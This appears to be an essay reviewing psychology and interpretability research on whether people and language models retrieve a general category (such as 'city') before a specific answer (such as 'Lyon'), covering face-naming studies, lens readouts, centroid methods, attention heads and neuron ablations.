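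Many names are, in Tulving's terms, available in memory but hard to access from a face. Burton and colleagues point out that in everyday life people have to recognize faces but recall names, which is harder. They showed 24 people 40 unfamiliar faces with names, then gave a recognition test for each. Participants were right for 85% of the names and only 73% of the faces, even when the names and photographs looked the same as before.

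*Brain-Potential Evidence for the Time Course of Access to Biographical Facts* (Abdel Rahman, Sommer and Schweinberger, 2002) describes two explanations for why people usually recall facts about a person faster than the person's name. In a serial model such as Bruce and Young's, the search for the name begins only after some facts have been retrieved. In a parallel model, both searches start together, and names take longer because of the way memory stores them. An occupation, for example, is linked to many people and may get support from all of them, while a full name is usually linked to only one. Both models predict that facts come before names for most faces, but only the serial model makes retrieving the name depend on retrieving facts.

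People can name very familiar faces faster than they can classify them. In *Naming very familiar people* (2005), Brédart, Brennen and colleagues found that participants named their own colleagues' faces faster than they classified them by highest degree in one experiment and by nationality in another. Calderwood and Burton found the same for personal acquaintances and highly familiar famous people in *Children and adults recall the names of highly familiar faces faster than semantic information* (2006). But the children in their study were slower to match less familiar famous faces to a name than to an occupation.

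These studies rule out the strict serial model, in which people always retrieve nationality before the name, because a name cannot depend on a fact that takes longer to retrieve. They are compatible with a weaker serial model in which some other fact, such as "the woman from the office next door", comes first, but they fit the parallel model more naturally. How often someone has used a name seems to matter more than a fixed order of steps.

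Cases of brain damage confirm that people can still know about a person after losing access to that person's name. Brédart's review *The cognitive psychology and neuroscience of naming people* (2017) describes a study of 11 patients with damage to the tip of the left temporal lobe. They named 58.1% of the famous people they recognized, while 90 healthy people named 85.0%. Another patient, JFJ, had great difficulty with people's names but otherwise normal language and normal knowledge about people.

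For moderately familiar people, the face studies support the claim that we recall facts before names better than the claim that we recall the kind of person before the particular person. Knowing facts without the name can mean knowing only a category, such as "a French politician". But it also includes remembering that you worked with a woman for three years, where she sat and what she said at her farewell party. Someone who remembers all this has already identified a specific person and is missing only her name.

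### Recalling an object's meaning and its appearance

In *Evidence that neural information flow is reversed between object perception and object reconstruction*, Linde-Domingo, Treder and colleagues (2019) timed how quickly people recall different features of a single object. Participants learned arbitrary pairs of words and objects. Later they saw a word, recalled its object and answered one of two questions about it: was it living or non-living, or had it appeared as a photograph or a drawing? Other participants answered the same questions while looking at the objects.

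When people could see the object, they were faster to say whether it was a photograph or a drawing (795 milliseconds) than whether it was living or non-living (842 milliseconds). From memory, they were faster to say whether it was living or non-living (2,334 milliseconds, against 2,502 for photograph or drawing). A second experiment found the same reversal. From memory, people were also more accurate about meaning than appearance, so they were not simply trading accuracy for speed.

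In a third experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 24 people and trained classifiers on it to distinguish living from non-living objects and photographs from drawings. During recall, the living/non-living classifier's confidence peaked an average of 1,772 milliseconds before people pressed a button to report that they had the object in mind. The photograph/drawing classifier's confidence peaked later, 1,646 milliseconds before the press. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.049), but a test that compared the order of the two peaks within each trial gave a clearer result. Because a peak shows when a signal is strongest, not when it begins, the behavior and the recordings together are stronger evidence than the recordings alone.

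Later work broadly agrees but makes the order look less fixed. *Feature-specific reaction times reveal a semanticisation of memories over time and with repeated remembering* (Lifanov, Linde-Domingo and Wimber, 2021) found that on a second day of testing, people who had practiced recalling the objects answered questions about meaning 290 milliseconds faster than questions about appearance, compared with 83 milliseconds for people who had only studied the pairs again. Repeatedly remembering something may strengthen its meaning relative to its appearance. *Reconstructing Spatiotemporal Trajectories of Visual Object Memories in the Human Brain* (Lifanov-Carr and colleagues, 2024) combined two kinds of brain recording and again found that recall moved from meaning towards appearance, but its path through the brain only partly retraced that of perception. *Neural dynamics of perceptual inference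 and its reversal during imagery* (Dijkstra, Ambrogioni and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar reversal when people imagine something.

Linde-Domingo and colleagues avoided a common problem by asking two questions that each had two possible answers, so the category did not have the advantage of fewer options. But they compared the category with a detail of appearance, not with the specific item. People retrieved "living thing" before "photograph", and the researchers did not test whether people also retrieved it before "dog" or the particular dog in the picture. A person might recall the dog first and then infer that the object was alive, just as Rosch and colleagues thought people inferred "furniture" from "chair".

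The best evidence for recall that depends on categories still comes from word lists. In *Hierarchical Retrieval Schemes in Recall of Categorized Word Lists* (Bower, Clark and colleagues, 1969), people learned words from nested categories, arranged either as a hierarchy or in random order. They recalled two to three times as many words with the hierarchy, and guessing from associations could not account for the difference. The benefit was smaller in recognition tests, which suggests that the hierarchy helped people retrieve words as well as store them. As in Tulving and Pearlstone's experiment, the lists encouraged people to search by category. A hierarchy based on associations instead of categories helped about as much, so the benefit may come from any orderly route through the list.

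The evidence that people retrieve the category first is stronger for recognizing pictures than for recalling facts. When people see a picture, they can use information about its broad category before finer information, although with enough time they verify the basic-level name fastest. In recall, people tend to retrieve meaning before appearance, and they usually retrieve facts about a person before the name unless the name is very familiar. None of these experiments timed the step from a category such as "a French city" to an item such as "Lyon", which matters most for factual questions.

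## Do language models settle on a category before the answer?

Researchers can read a language model's residual stream after every layer to estimate what the model has retrieved so far, which they cannot do with a person halfway through recalling "Lyon". General words often appear in these readings at earlier layers than specific ones. In most of the published examples, however, the prompt had already supplied the general word, and the main experiments do not compare the category and the specific answer on equal terms.

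### Category words in the Jacobian lens

In one experiment from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the researchers told Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while silently doing something else. They applied the J-lens halfway through the word "crookedly". When the silent task was to work out 3² − 2, the lens showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". In the last few layers, these words gave way to "edly", the next piece of "crookedly".

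In a counting task, the model had to track how many characters were in each line of a text. At the end of a 40-character line, the lens showed "lines", "sentence" and "length" in earlier layers and "forty" in later ones. The order was less clear when the researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying. "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "fruit", "thoughts" and "imagine" appeared with it in the middle ones.

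In each case, the prompt named or implied the general word. "Citrus fruits" contains "fruit", an instruction to count the characters in each line implies "length", and 3² − 2 is recognizable as arithmetic before it is solved. "Arithmetic" also describes the task rather than the answer, "seven", whose category would be "number". A model that represents its instructions first and the result second would produce the same readings without retrieving any category.

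The evidence that the category comes first also comes from a few chosen examples. Gurnee and colleagues ran many trials of all three tasks, but they counted how often the target, such as "orange" or "seven", appeared in the lens, not how often a category word appeared before it.

Another of their experiments suggests that a category word may appear because the question calls for it. They gave the model the same passage with one of two questions before it. When they asked which part of speech the next word would be, words for "adjective" appeared in the lens at three positions in the passage. When they asked only for the next word, no such word appeared, though the model correctly continued with an adjective, "unacceptable". The model must have used information about the part of speech both times. So the model may have information about the category even when "city" does not appear in a J-lens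 reading. If "city" does appear, that may reflect the question more than how the model finds the answer.

The J-lens can detect a real order of steps. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which requires computing 21, then 42, then 49. None of these numbers is in the prompt, and none is more general than the others. At the last position, 21 reached the top of the list around 71% of the way through the model, 42 followed about eight percentage points later, and 49 got there only in the final layers. All three had been climbing the list together before that, so the researchers could have missed the order if they had looked only at when each number began to rise.

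The lens may also favor general words. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, worked out which directions survive the averaging on which it depends. If $J$ is the averaged Jacobian at some layer and $v$ is a direction of length one, the strength of the lens's response to $v$ is a product of three factors:

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

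The first factor, $a(v)$, is how much a small nudge along $v$ changes the final layer on average. The other two lie between 0 and 1 and measure how constant that effect stays from one token position to the next ($\rho_\tau$) and from one context to another ($\rho_c$). Ostrow and colleagues give the overall topic of a document as an example of content that stays constant across positions.

The lens might pick up "arithmetic" more easily than "nine", even if the model represented both equally strongly, because "arithmetic" applies to the whole silent calculation and "nine" matters for only one step. This bias toward lasting content has to disappear by the last layer, where no processing remains to average over and the J-lens reduces to the model's ordinary output step. If it fades from layer to layer, it could by itself make "arithmetic" appear before "nine", though nobody knows how much of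 the observed order it explains.

### From common words to valid options

Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to follow the top-ranked words through the layers of four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. They describe a "guess-then-refine" process, in which early layers favor frequent words and later layers replace them with words that fit the context. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens were among the ten most frequent in English Wikipedia, compared with only about a third of the model's final predictions. About 80% of these first-layer guesses changed by the last layer.

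The logit lens shows the opposite, with rare tokens dominating the early layers, but Gupta and colleagues think it fails there. To check that the tuned lens had not just learned to favor common words, they retrained it with the influence of the word "the" cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" still dominated the early readings. These readings may not be guesses by the model, however. When a vector carries little usable information about the model's final output, a lens trained to match that output does best by scoring each word according to its overall frequency, so the early readings may mean only that the lens cannot read the answer yet.

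Category words might also appear first because of their frequency. "City" is a much more common word than "Lyon". If early readings favor common words, a category's name will tend to outrank its members whether or not the model has settled on the category.

The next phase looks more like choosing a category. Gupta and colleagues gave the models four worked examples followed by a question with a fixed set of answers, such as the letters A to D or the words "positive" and "negative". In the first half of the layers, the valid answers rose to the top of the list together. The models then chose among them in the remaining layers.

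They also tested this without a lens. They took the vector from the answer position while Pythia-6.9B was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and pasted it into the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in an early layer, but it answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one, so by then the vector determined what kind of answer the model would give.

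This is good evidence about when the model settles on the set of possible answers, but weaker evidence that it does so before choosing one, because the score counted "positive" and "negative" together. The result would have been the same if the pasted vector already contained the specific answer, "negative". Testing the order would require finding the layer at which a pasted vector starts to transfer the correct word of the two.

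The worked examples had also shown the model which answers were valid, so it could have copied them. But in the middle layers of Llama3-8B, "neutral" ranked near the top in the task about positive and negative texts, although it was not one of the options. "Neutral" belongs to the same category, so the model seems to have represented something like "words for the tone of a text" and not only the two options.

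For factual questions, Gupta and colleagues recorded the layer at which each token of a correct answer first became the model's top prediction. Single-token answers did so at around layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama3-8B, which both have 32 layers. The first token of a longer answer, such as "New" in "New York City", did so at around layer 25 in both. Later tokens needed fewer layers because the model had already written the start of the answer. In three-token answers, Pythia-6.9B reached the first token at around layer 27, the second at 20 and the third at 12.

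The difference between short and long answers disappeared when the models answered wrongly, so these figures apply only to successful recall. They also don't show when the category appears, and the tuned lens may not detect it even if the model used it.

### A category can appear as a crowd of its members

The valid options in Gupta and colleagues' experiment rose together without any word for what they had in common. J-lens readings show something similar. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of 80 words. After the word "shark", the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean", a mixture of similar animals and things connected with the sea. After eight animals, animal words dominated the readings. Nearly all 80 animals on the list appeared in the lens, including those the model had not read yet. When the list switched to colors, most of the animals disappeared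 from the readings after one color.

A similar pattern appeared with numbers in the counting task. Along with "forty", the lens showed 39, 41, 43, "thirty" and "fifty". The model apparently represented the approximate length as a group of nearby numbers.

This makes it harder to tell when category information appears. A researcher who looks only for the word "animal" may miss a category that is clearly present. Searching for a specific answer may detect it too early, because "Lyon" can rank high as one of many French cities before the model has singled it out. As in the example with six cities, the important measurements are how far "Lyon" stands out from "Marseille" and when it starts to.

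Lu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *HyperLens*, offer a further example of such a crowd. Their readout takes a vector from a middle layer $i$ and sends it through the last $m$ of the model's $N$ layers before translating it into words:

$$D_m(h_i) = W_U\, f_N\big(\cdots f_{N-m+1}(h_i)\big).$$

Here $f_N$ is the last layer, and $m = 0$ gives the logit lens. Lu and colleagues asked eight models for the most popular neural network architecture in the world, with reasons. In the middle layers of Llama3-8B, the readout showed the architectures "CNN", "RNN" and "LSTM" long before the model settled on its output. In Qwen2.5-7B, it showed "I", "want" and "know". They interpret this as narrowing "from abstract intents to concrete entities in a coarse to fine manner".

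That is an interpretation of one prompt, with no count of how often the pattern occurs. The question contains the words "neural network architecture", so the category was again available from the start, and "I want to know" is not a category of answer. If a vector from layer 15 passes through the last five layers before it is read, those layers may also have produced "CNN". The example illustrates several candidates appearing before one answer, but it can't establish the layer at which any of them first appeared.

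### When the specific answer becomes readable

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, measured how well a model's internal state separates a specific answer from others of the same kind. The 2,256 facts in the study had 62 possible answers: 24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports. For each answer $a$ and each layer, Rana averaged the vectors at the last position of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer. This average is the answer's centroid, $c_a$. The method then assigns a new question, with vector $h_q$, to the nearest centroid:

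$$\hat{a}_q = \underset{a \in A_q}{\arg\min}\; \lVert W(h_q) - W(c_a) \rVert.$$

$W$ rescales the vectors so that a few large dimensions do not dominate the distances, and $A_q$ contains only answers of the type the question asks for, such as the 24 countries. An answer counts as readable if the nearest centroid is that of the answer the model gave, whether or not it was correct.

In all four models tested, the share of readable answers jumped within a single layer:

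| Model | Layers | Layer of the jump | Readable one layer before | Readable at the jump | Highest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 35% | 74% | 86% |

With the answers shuffled among the questions, the method was right only 6% to 8% of the time. A version that used the spelling of the question without the model reached 11% to 18%, presumably because names can hint at the answer, for example by sounding Japanese. Before the jump, readability was already above both figures but was not growing. This looks more like the arrival of information that was previously absent or in another form, and does not fit a single signal that grows steadily from the first layer.

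The centroids reflect the answer rather than the topic of the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, centroids built from only one type of question, such as questions about people's citizenship, still identified the country in questions about towns and films 91% of the time. The models also use them to produce answers. Shifting the vector of a wrongly answered question from the wrong answer's centroid to the right one's late in the network made the models give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases. The same shift before the jump worked at most 1% of the time.

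The sharpness of the jump varies by measure and by type of answer. Questions with the same answer continued to move closer together for about ten layers after the jump. Readability rose by only 7 to 19 percentage points at the jump for sports, compared with 41 to 52 for countries, cities and languages. The reason for the smaller rise is unclear, because sports are the only answers in the set that are not names, but they are also the smallest group and come from a single type of question.

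Rana also looked at questions that a model answered wrongly but got right in a multiple-choice test. At the layer of the jump, the right answer's centroid was typically the nearest or second nearest to the question's vector. For the other questions the model answered wrongly, the right answer's centroid typically ranked between fourth and eighth. So when the specific answer becomes readable, the vector can already contain more than a category, namely a short list of candidates with the right one near the top.

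These results don't show whether kinds of answer separate before individual answers do, because the method compares countries only with other countries. Adding cities and languages would not help much, because the questions already name the category ("What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?"). A better test would use a category that the question leaves out, such as the continent. It would check whether, before the jump, when the nearest centroid is the wrong country, that country is still South American more often than chance and the spelling of the name would predict. If so, the model would have part of the answer before it had "Argentina".

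### Abrupt commitment to one reading

Gurnee and colleagues found another abrupt change when they gave Claude an ambiguous word. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the vector that enters the model for a country's name with a mixture of two countries, $(1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$. They then measured where the resulting vector at each layer, $h(\alpha)$, lay on the line between the vectors for the two pure countries. One can write this position as

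$$s(\alpha) = \frac{\big(h(\alpha)-h(0)\big)\cdot\big(h(1)-h(0)\big)}{\lVert h(1)-h(0)\rVert^2},$$

which is 0 for pure country B and 1 for pure country A.

In early layers, $s$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$, so a mixture of the two names produced a mixture inside the model. From about 38% of the way through the layers, $s$ stayed close to 0 or 1 and switched abruptly between them at some value of $\alpha$. The experiment covered 16 pairs of countries in 40 sentences. The measure $s$ does not depend on the J-lens.

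This test comes from a comparison with "ignition" in the brain, a sudden surge of activity that occurs when a stimulus becomes conscious. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, first wrote that ignition in the model "remains to be fully demonstrated". After seeing the results for ambiguous words, they added that later layers quickly move to an all-or-none representation of one possibility.

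The experiment does not test whether the model settles on a category before an answer, because it mixed two countries and so the category was never in doubt. Comparing that mixture with one of, say, a country and a language could show whether the model settles on the category in an earlier layer than the specific item. Even then, the experiment would test how a model interprets a word it reads, which may differ from how it recalls an answer.

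### Where in the sentence the answer first appears

The order can also depend on which word a researcher looks at. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and contributed to the same commentary, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the word "Jordan", the model retrieves information about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before it has processed the words that call for a sport.

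In that case, the model has retrieved the specific answer before it reads the category. The order may look different at the last word. "Sport" is right there, while "basketball" has to come from several words back, so a readout at that position could show "sport" in an earlier layer than "basketball". Rana suggests, but has not tested, that the answer reaches the last position only at the layer of the jump. Zahedi and colleagues similarly found that "Texas" was readable at an earlier word, "Dallas". A category-first order at the last position may therefore reflect when information arrives there rather than when the model retrieved it.

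### Easier to read is not the same as earlier

Lu (2026), in *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, studied a different kind of model. A diffusion language model does not write from left to right. It starts from a text with missing tokens and fills them in over a series of steps, during which it can revise its predictions. Lu hid 40% of the tokens in passages from Wikipedia, let the model LLaDA-8B fill them in over 32 steps, and trained probes on its final-layer activations to identify the hidden tokens at different levels of detail:

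| What the probe identified | First step | Last step |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 57.9% | 60.2% |
| Coarse semantic label | 59.8% | 62.3% |
| Exact token | 13.4% | 15.5% |

Lu's probes read coarse labels far more accurately than exact tokens. Lu concludes that the labels are recoverable "earlier and more robustly", but there is no sign that they came earlier. The probes could read both at the first step, and accuracy on each then improved by only about two percentage points. When Lu trained a separate probe for each step, exact tokens were most readable at the first one.

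Most of the gap could come from the token probe having a harder task. The semantic probe chose among six labels, such as "entity", "number" and "punctuation", while the token probe chose among about 3,400 tokens. A third of the test tokens never appeared in the token probe's training data, so it had almost no chance of identifying them. On the tokens that did appear there, its final accuracy was 23.4%.

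These results do not rule out the category emerging before the answer across the layers. Each of the 32 steps is a complete pass through the model, and Lu recorded only the final layer, so this could have happened before the first measurement. Whether order is measured across steps or layers matters for other comparisons too. In the diffusion model, predictions of nouns settled after an average of 4.1 steps and those of function words, such as "the", after 4.9. Across the layers of Gupta and colleagues' models, function words became the top prediction at around layer 5, and nouns and verbs at around layer 20.

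### How general the order is

Researchers have found general content before specific content in several models, using different methods. The J-lens sequences come mainly from Claude. The gathering of valid options appeared in four open models, on tasks with a short list of permitted answers. Rana's jump also appeared in four open models, but it gives the timing of the specific answer only.

Nanda and two of his students built a J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 short texts, instead of the thousand that Gurnee and colleagues used, and reproduced several of the original findings. They also found a category that the prompt had not named. After "the drummer boy marched in line," and a line break, the lens showed Chinese expressions for "what does it mean", followed by "song" or "poem". The genre appeared earlier when additional text made it clear. This is a better example than "citrus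 fruits" because the model had to infer the category. But "poem" is the category of the text the model was reading, not of an answer it had to recall. Nanda describes the finding as preliminary.

The J-lens did not work on GPT-2, a family of much smaller models from 2019. In the smallest version, the logit lens showed the model's next token better than the J-lens did in all 11 layers tested, and in the next larger version it did so in 22 of 23. Fitting the J-lens on five times as much text did not help. This result does not contradict the readings from Claude, because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2 and the test measured how well the lenses recover upcoming words, not categories. But researchers should check the J-lens on a new model before they trust the order in which it shows words.

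One variant of the lens seemed to perform best in 7 of the 11 layers, but it produced only nine different top tokens across 60 texts, all of them commas, spaces and other filler. A readout can score well by showing common tokens, so there is also reason to be cautious about common words such as "city".

No experiment has combined questions whose wording does not reveal the category, such as those about polonium and curium, with equally difficult probes for the category and the specific answer. Researchers would have to apply both probes at every word of the question, because the answer may first appear well before the last word. If the category probe then beat chance in an earlier layer than the probe for the specific answer, the usual explanations (a hint in the question, fewer options, a more common word) would not be enough to account for the result.

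## Does the category help a model find the answer?

A model might complete "The Colosseum is in the country of" with "Italy" in either of two ways. In sequential narrowing, it first represents "country" and then uses that to look up the right fact about the Colosseum. This would be the strong kind of dependence on the category. In parallel addition, it retrieves facts about the Colosseum whatever the question is, separately raises the scores of countries in general, and adds the two together. This is the weak kind, since the category just favors Italy over other things the model has retrieved, such as Rome.

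Researchers call the Colosseum the subject of this sentence and "is in the country of" the relation. A relation usually specifies a category, but it is narrower than one, since "was born in the city of" and "died in the city of" both call for a city. In parallel addition, the score of a possible answer $a$ splits into a part that depends on the subject $s$ and a part that depends on the relation $r$:

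$$\text{score}(a) = S(a, s) + R(a, r).$$

In sequential narrowing, the relation changes what the model retrieves about the subject, so the score does not split like this. Researchers can compare the two accounts by changing the relation and checking whether the subject's contribution changes.

### From the subject to the end of the sentence

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) described recall as a three-step process in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied two older open models, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 sentences that it completed correctly.

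First, MLPs in the early layers add facts about the subject to the vector at its last token. When Geva and colleagues translated these vectors into words, the vector for the quarterback Joe Montana gave "football", "NFL" and "throws". In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words for a typical subject came from a list of uncommon words in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. This enrichment happens before the model reads the words that specify what kind of fact is needed, as in Nanda's example of Michael Jordan.

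Next, information about the relation moves to the last token, "of", where the model predicts the answer. Finally, attention heads in later layers copy the matching fact from the subject's vector to the last token. Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions.

Researchers tested when the last token needs each kind of information by stopping it from reading certain words for several layers in a row. Blocking the relation lowered the probability of the answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking the subject lowered it by up to 60%. The relation mattered in earlier layers than the subject, even in sentences with a different word order, so information about the category tends to reach the last token first.

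Geva and colleagues describe the last step as a query, in which the last token uses the relation to select a fact about the subject. That would be sequential narrowing, but the blocking experiment would give similar results if the relation and the subject each raised the score of "Italy" separately and the relation did so earlier.

Where the facts are located also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early MLPs are important in GPT-type models but finds that attention matters more than MLPs in Qwen models.

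### Adding two kinds of evidence

The attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b are evidence for parallel addition. The paper calls a head a relation head if, on average, the relation's words contribute more than ten times as much as the subject's words to the head's boost to the right answer. Subject heads show the reverse pattern, and mixed heads fall in between. MLPs at the last token also boost many answers of the right kind.

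Some invented scores show why a model might need both sources:

| Possible answer | Boost from "Colosseum" | Boost from "in the country of" | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 3 | 3 | 6 | 75% |
| Rome | 4 | 0 | 4 | 10% |
| France | 0 | 4 | 4 | 10% |
| Spain | 0 | 3 | 3 | 4% |
| ruins | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1% |

With the subject's scores alone, the model would answer "Rome" and give Italy a probability of 24%. With the relation's scores alone, it would answer "France" and give Italy 21%. Italy is the top answer only because it scores fairly high on both lists. The relation boosts Italy and Spain equally, so it doesn't help the model choose between them.

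Pythia-2.8b's ranking for this sentence looks like such a sum, with "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. One subject head that usually supplies people's sports gave "fight" for the Colosseum, which is a reasonable association but doesn't help name a country.

Across 106 prompts covering ten relations, relation heads supplied 24% of the right answer's score, subject heads 18%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the score. Chughtai and colleagues also removed the direct contribution of each source and measured how much worse the predictions became. For questions about a landmark's country, their figures imply that the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 60% to 17% without the subject heads and to 2% without the relation heads. For questions about an athlete's sport, it fell from about 51% to 9% without the relation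 heads but only to 45% without the subject heads, perhaps because the mixed heads also supply information about the athlete.

The relation heads therefore have a large effect on the answer, though they hardly distinguish one country from another. The answer depends on them in the weak sense that, without them, words of the wrong kind can outscore the right country.

### Does the relation change what the model retrieves?

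If the scores simply add up, the relation heads should do the same thing for every subject. Chughtai and colleagues tested this by swapping the outputs of the top five relation heads between sentences about different athletes, and on average the predictions did not get worse. Swapping them between sentences about different landmarks had only a slight effect. The subject heads mostly supplied the same facts regardless of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of cases in which the relation changed how strongly a head read the subject, all involving facts about countries. One head read the subject more strongly when the sentence called for a country or city.

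The separation was less clean in a larger model, Pythia-6.9b. One head read only the relation's words but still raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. Information about the athlete had moved to the words "plays the sport of" before the head read them. When the researchers blocked that movement, the head raised the same sports for every athlete.

More recent evidence suggests that the relation does affect how a model processes the subject. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) studied how four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters recall facts that change over time. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but if the year is 2020, it is Juventus.

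When the researchers replaced the relation with another, the last token used a different mix of attention heads to read the subject. Changing only the year had a much smaller effect in every layer of all four models. They then picked the 10% of heads whose reading of the subject changed most with the relation, and removed what these heads passed from the subject to the last token. This changed the model's top answer in 52% to 67% of cases, compared with 8% to 12% when they removed similarly large contributions from other heads in the same layers.

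This is evidence against a strict version of parallel addition, in which the model reads the subject the same way for every relation. But it doesn't establish that the category directs a search. Two relations can differ in much more than the kind of answer they require, and removing information about Ronaldo would make the answer worse even if the choice of heads didn't matter. A more direct test would keep the subject fixed, change only which heads read it, and check whether the model then gave a different kind of fact.

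Niwa and colleagues' main result is that the year affects the answer by two routes. In one, the subject's tokens attend to the year, so the vector for "Ronaldo" already favors the right club before the model reaches "played for". In the other, the last token attends to the year directly, and MLPs in the upper layers use it to make one club more likely.

To see how the routes combine, Niwa and colleagues let each of four models use only one route at a time and measured how far the right answer's score rose above that of an answer for another year. In three models, the sum of the two separate gains was within 5% of the gain with both routes open, and in the fourth it was 7% lower. In 73% to 82% of the cases where at least one route helped on its own, both did.

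A year selects one of several clubs Ronaldo played for and is not itself a category, so these results don't show that category evidence adds to subject evidence in the same way. But they do show addition in models newer than Pythia and for a different kind of information. The year also narrows the search by changing what the model represents about the subject, so a model can use both addition and narrowing for a single answer.

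### Switching off the neurons for a relation

Another way to test whether models depend on the relation is to disable the parts that respond to it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in two Llama-2 models in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*. For each of 12 relations, such as a company's chief executive or a star's constellation, they found the 3,000 neurons (single units inside an MLP) whose activity best distinguished questions about that relation from other questions. The smaller model has 835,584 neurons.

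They set the output of the 3,000 neurons to zero and asked the model 50 new questions about the same relation, with companies or stars they had not used to find the neurons. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. The neurons must therefore do something the model needs for many facts of the same type.

The size of the effect varied widely. Switching off only 50 neurons cut the smaller model's accuracy on constellations from 80% to 50%, but the same model still correctly answered about 20% of questions about people's occupations with 50,000 neurons off. The facts the models could still recall tended to be more common in a large collection of text similar to their training data, though the difference was statistically significant only in the larger model.

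These neurons do not necessarily represent the category of the answer. A model that can't tell what a question asks for will do badly even if it never uses categories to find answers. Liu and colleagues also looked for neurons that respond to kinds of things, such as companies and cities, and found that most neurons responded to either a kind of thing or a relation, but not both. Some neurons did overlap, for example those for cities and those for the location of a company's headquarters. But they identified the city neurons from sentences about cities, so these neurons may help a model read about a city rather than answer with one.

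One of their results does resemble sequential narrowing. In both models, switching off the neurons for a person's sport greatly reduced accuracy on questions about the person's position, such as quarterback, but switching off the neurons for position had no comparable effect on questions about the sport. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand the sport before it can infer the position. The sport is coarse information about the position, as "France" is about "Lyon".

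A similar comparison gave no consistent result. Switching off the neurons for a landmark's country improved answers about its continent in the smaller model and made them worse in the larger one. The 12 relations give many pairs to compare, so the asymmetry between sport and position could be peculiar to that pair. The asymmetry would be more convincing if the models tended to give positions from the wrong sport when the sport neurons were switched off.

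### An intermediate step need not be a category

Some recall proceeds in stages, but the earlier stage often contains a specific item rather than a category. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) examines how the 12-layer GPT-2 small names capitals. At layer 9, attention heads copy the country's name, such as "France", to the last token. At layer 10, the capital overtakes the country in logit-lens readings. Lv and colleagues attribute this to a later MLP that works like a function, get_capital(X), with France as X. The stages partly overlap, because one of the heads that copy the country's name also supplies some capitals by itself.

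If this account is right, the answer depends on an earlier result. But "France" is the subject of the question, not the category of "Paris", so the model isn't going from a general answer to a more specific one.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. "Dallas" activates a representation of Texas, while "capital" activates one that promotes capital cities in general, labeled "say a capital". Both representations then raise the score of "Austin". The model gets from Dallas to Texas before it reaches Austin, but "say a capital" activates in parallel and isn't needed to work out that Dallas is in Texas.

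*MicroLens* showed that, in another model, swapping "Texas" for "California" changes the answer to Sacramento. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports the same kind of experiment on Claude. For one prompt, "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the J-lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction, Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

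They repeated this with 50 questions that each required an unstated intermediate step, replacing that step with a random item of the same kind. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's top choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the directions for "spider" and "ant" could have changed the answer without any reasoning about animals, if the "spider" direction contained a little of "8" and the "ant" direction a little of "6". To check this, the researchers also swapped the directions for the answers themselves and compared the layers at which the two swaps worked. The swap of intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier, so the model apparently uses the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

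This is good evidence for staged computation, but not for retrieving a category first. The category of "8" is "number", not "spider". The prompt already supplies that category in the phrase "the number of legs", and the swap did not change it.

Another experiment from the same work comes closer to changing a category. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language. Claude named Gabriel García Márquez. After they swapped the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo. Across eight passages, Claude's answers to questions like this matched the new language in almost every trial.

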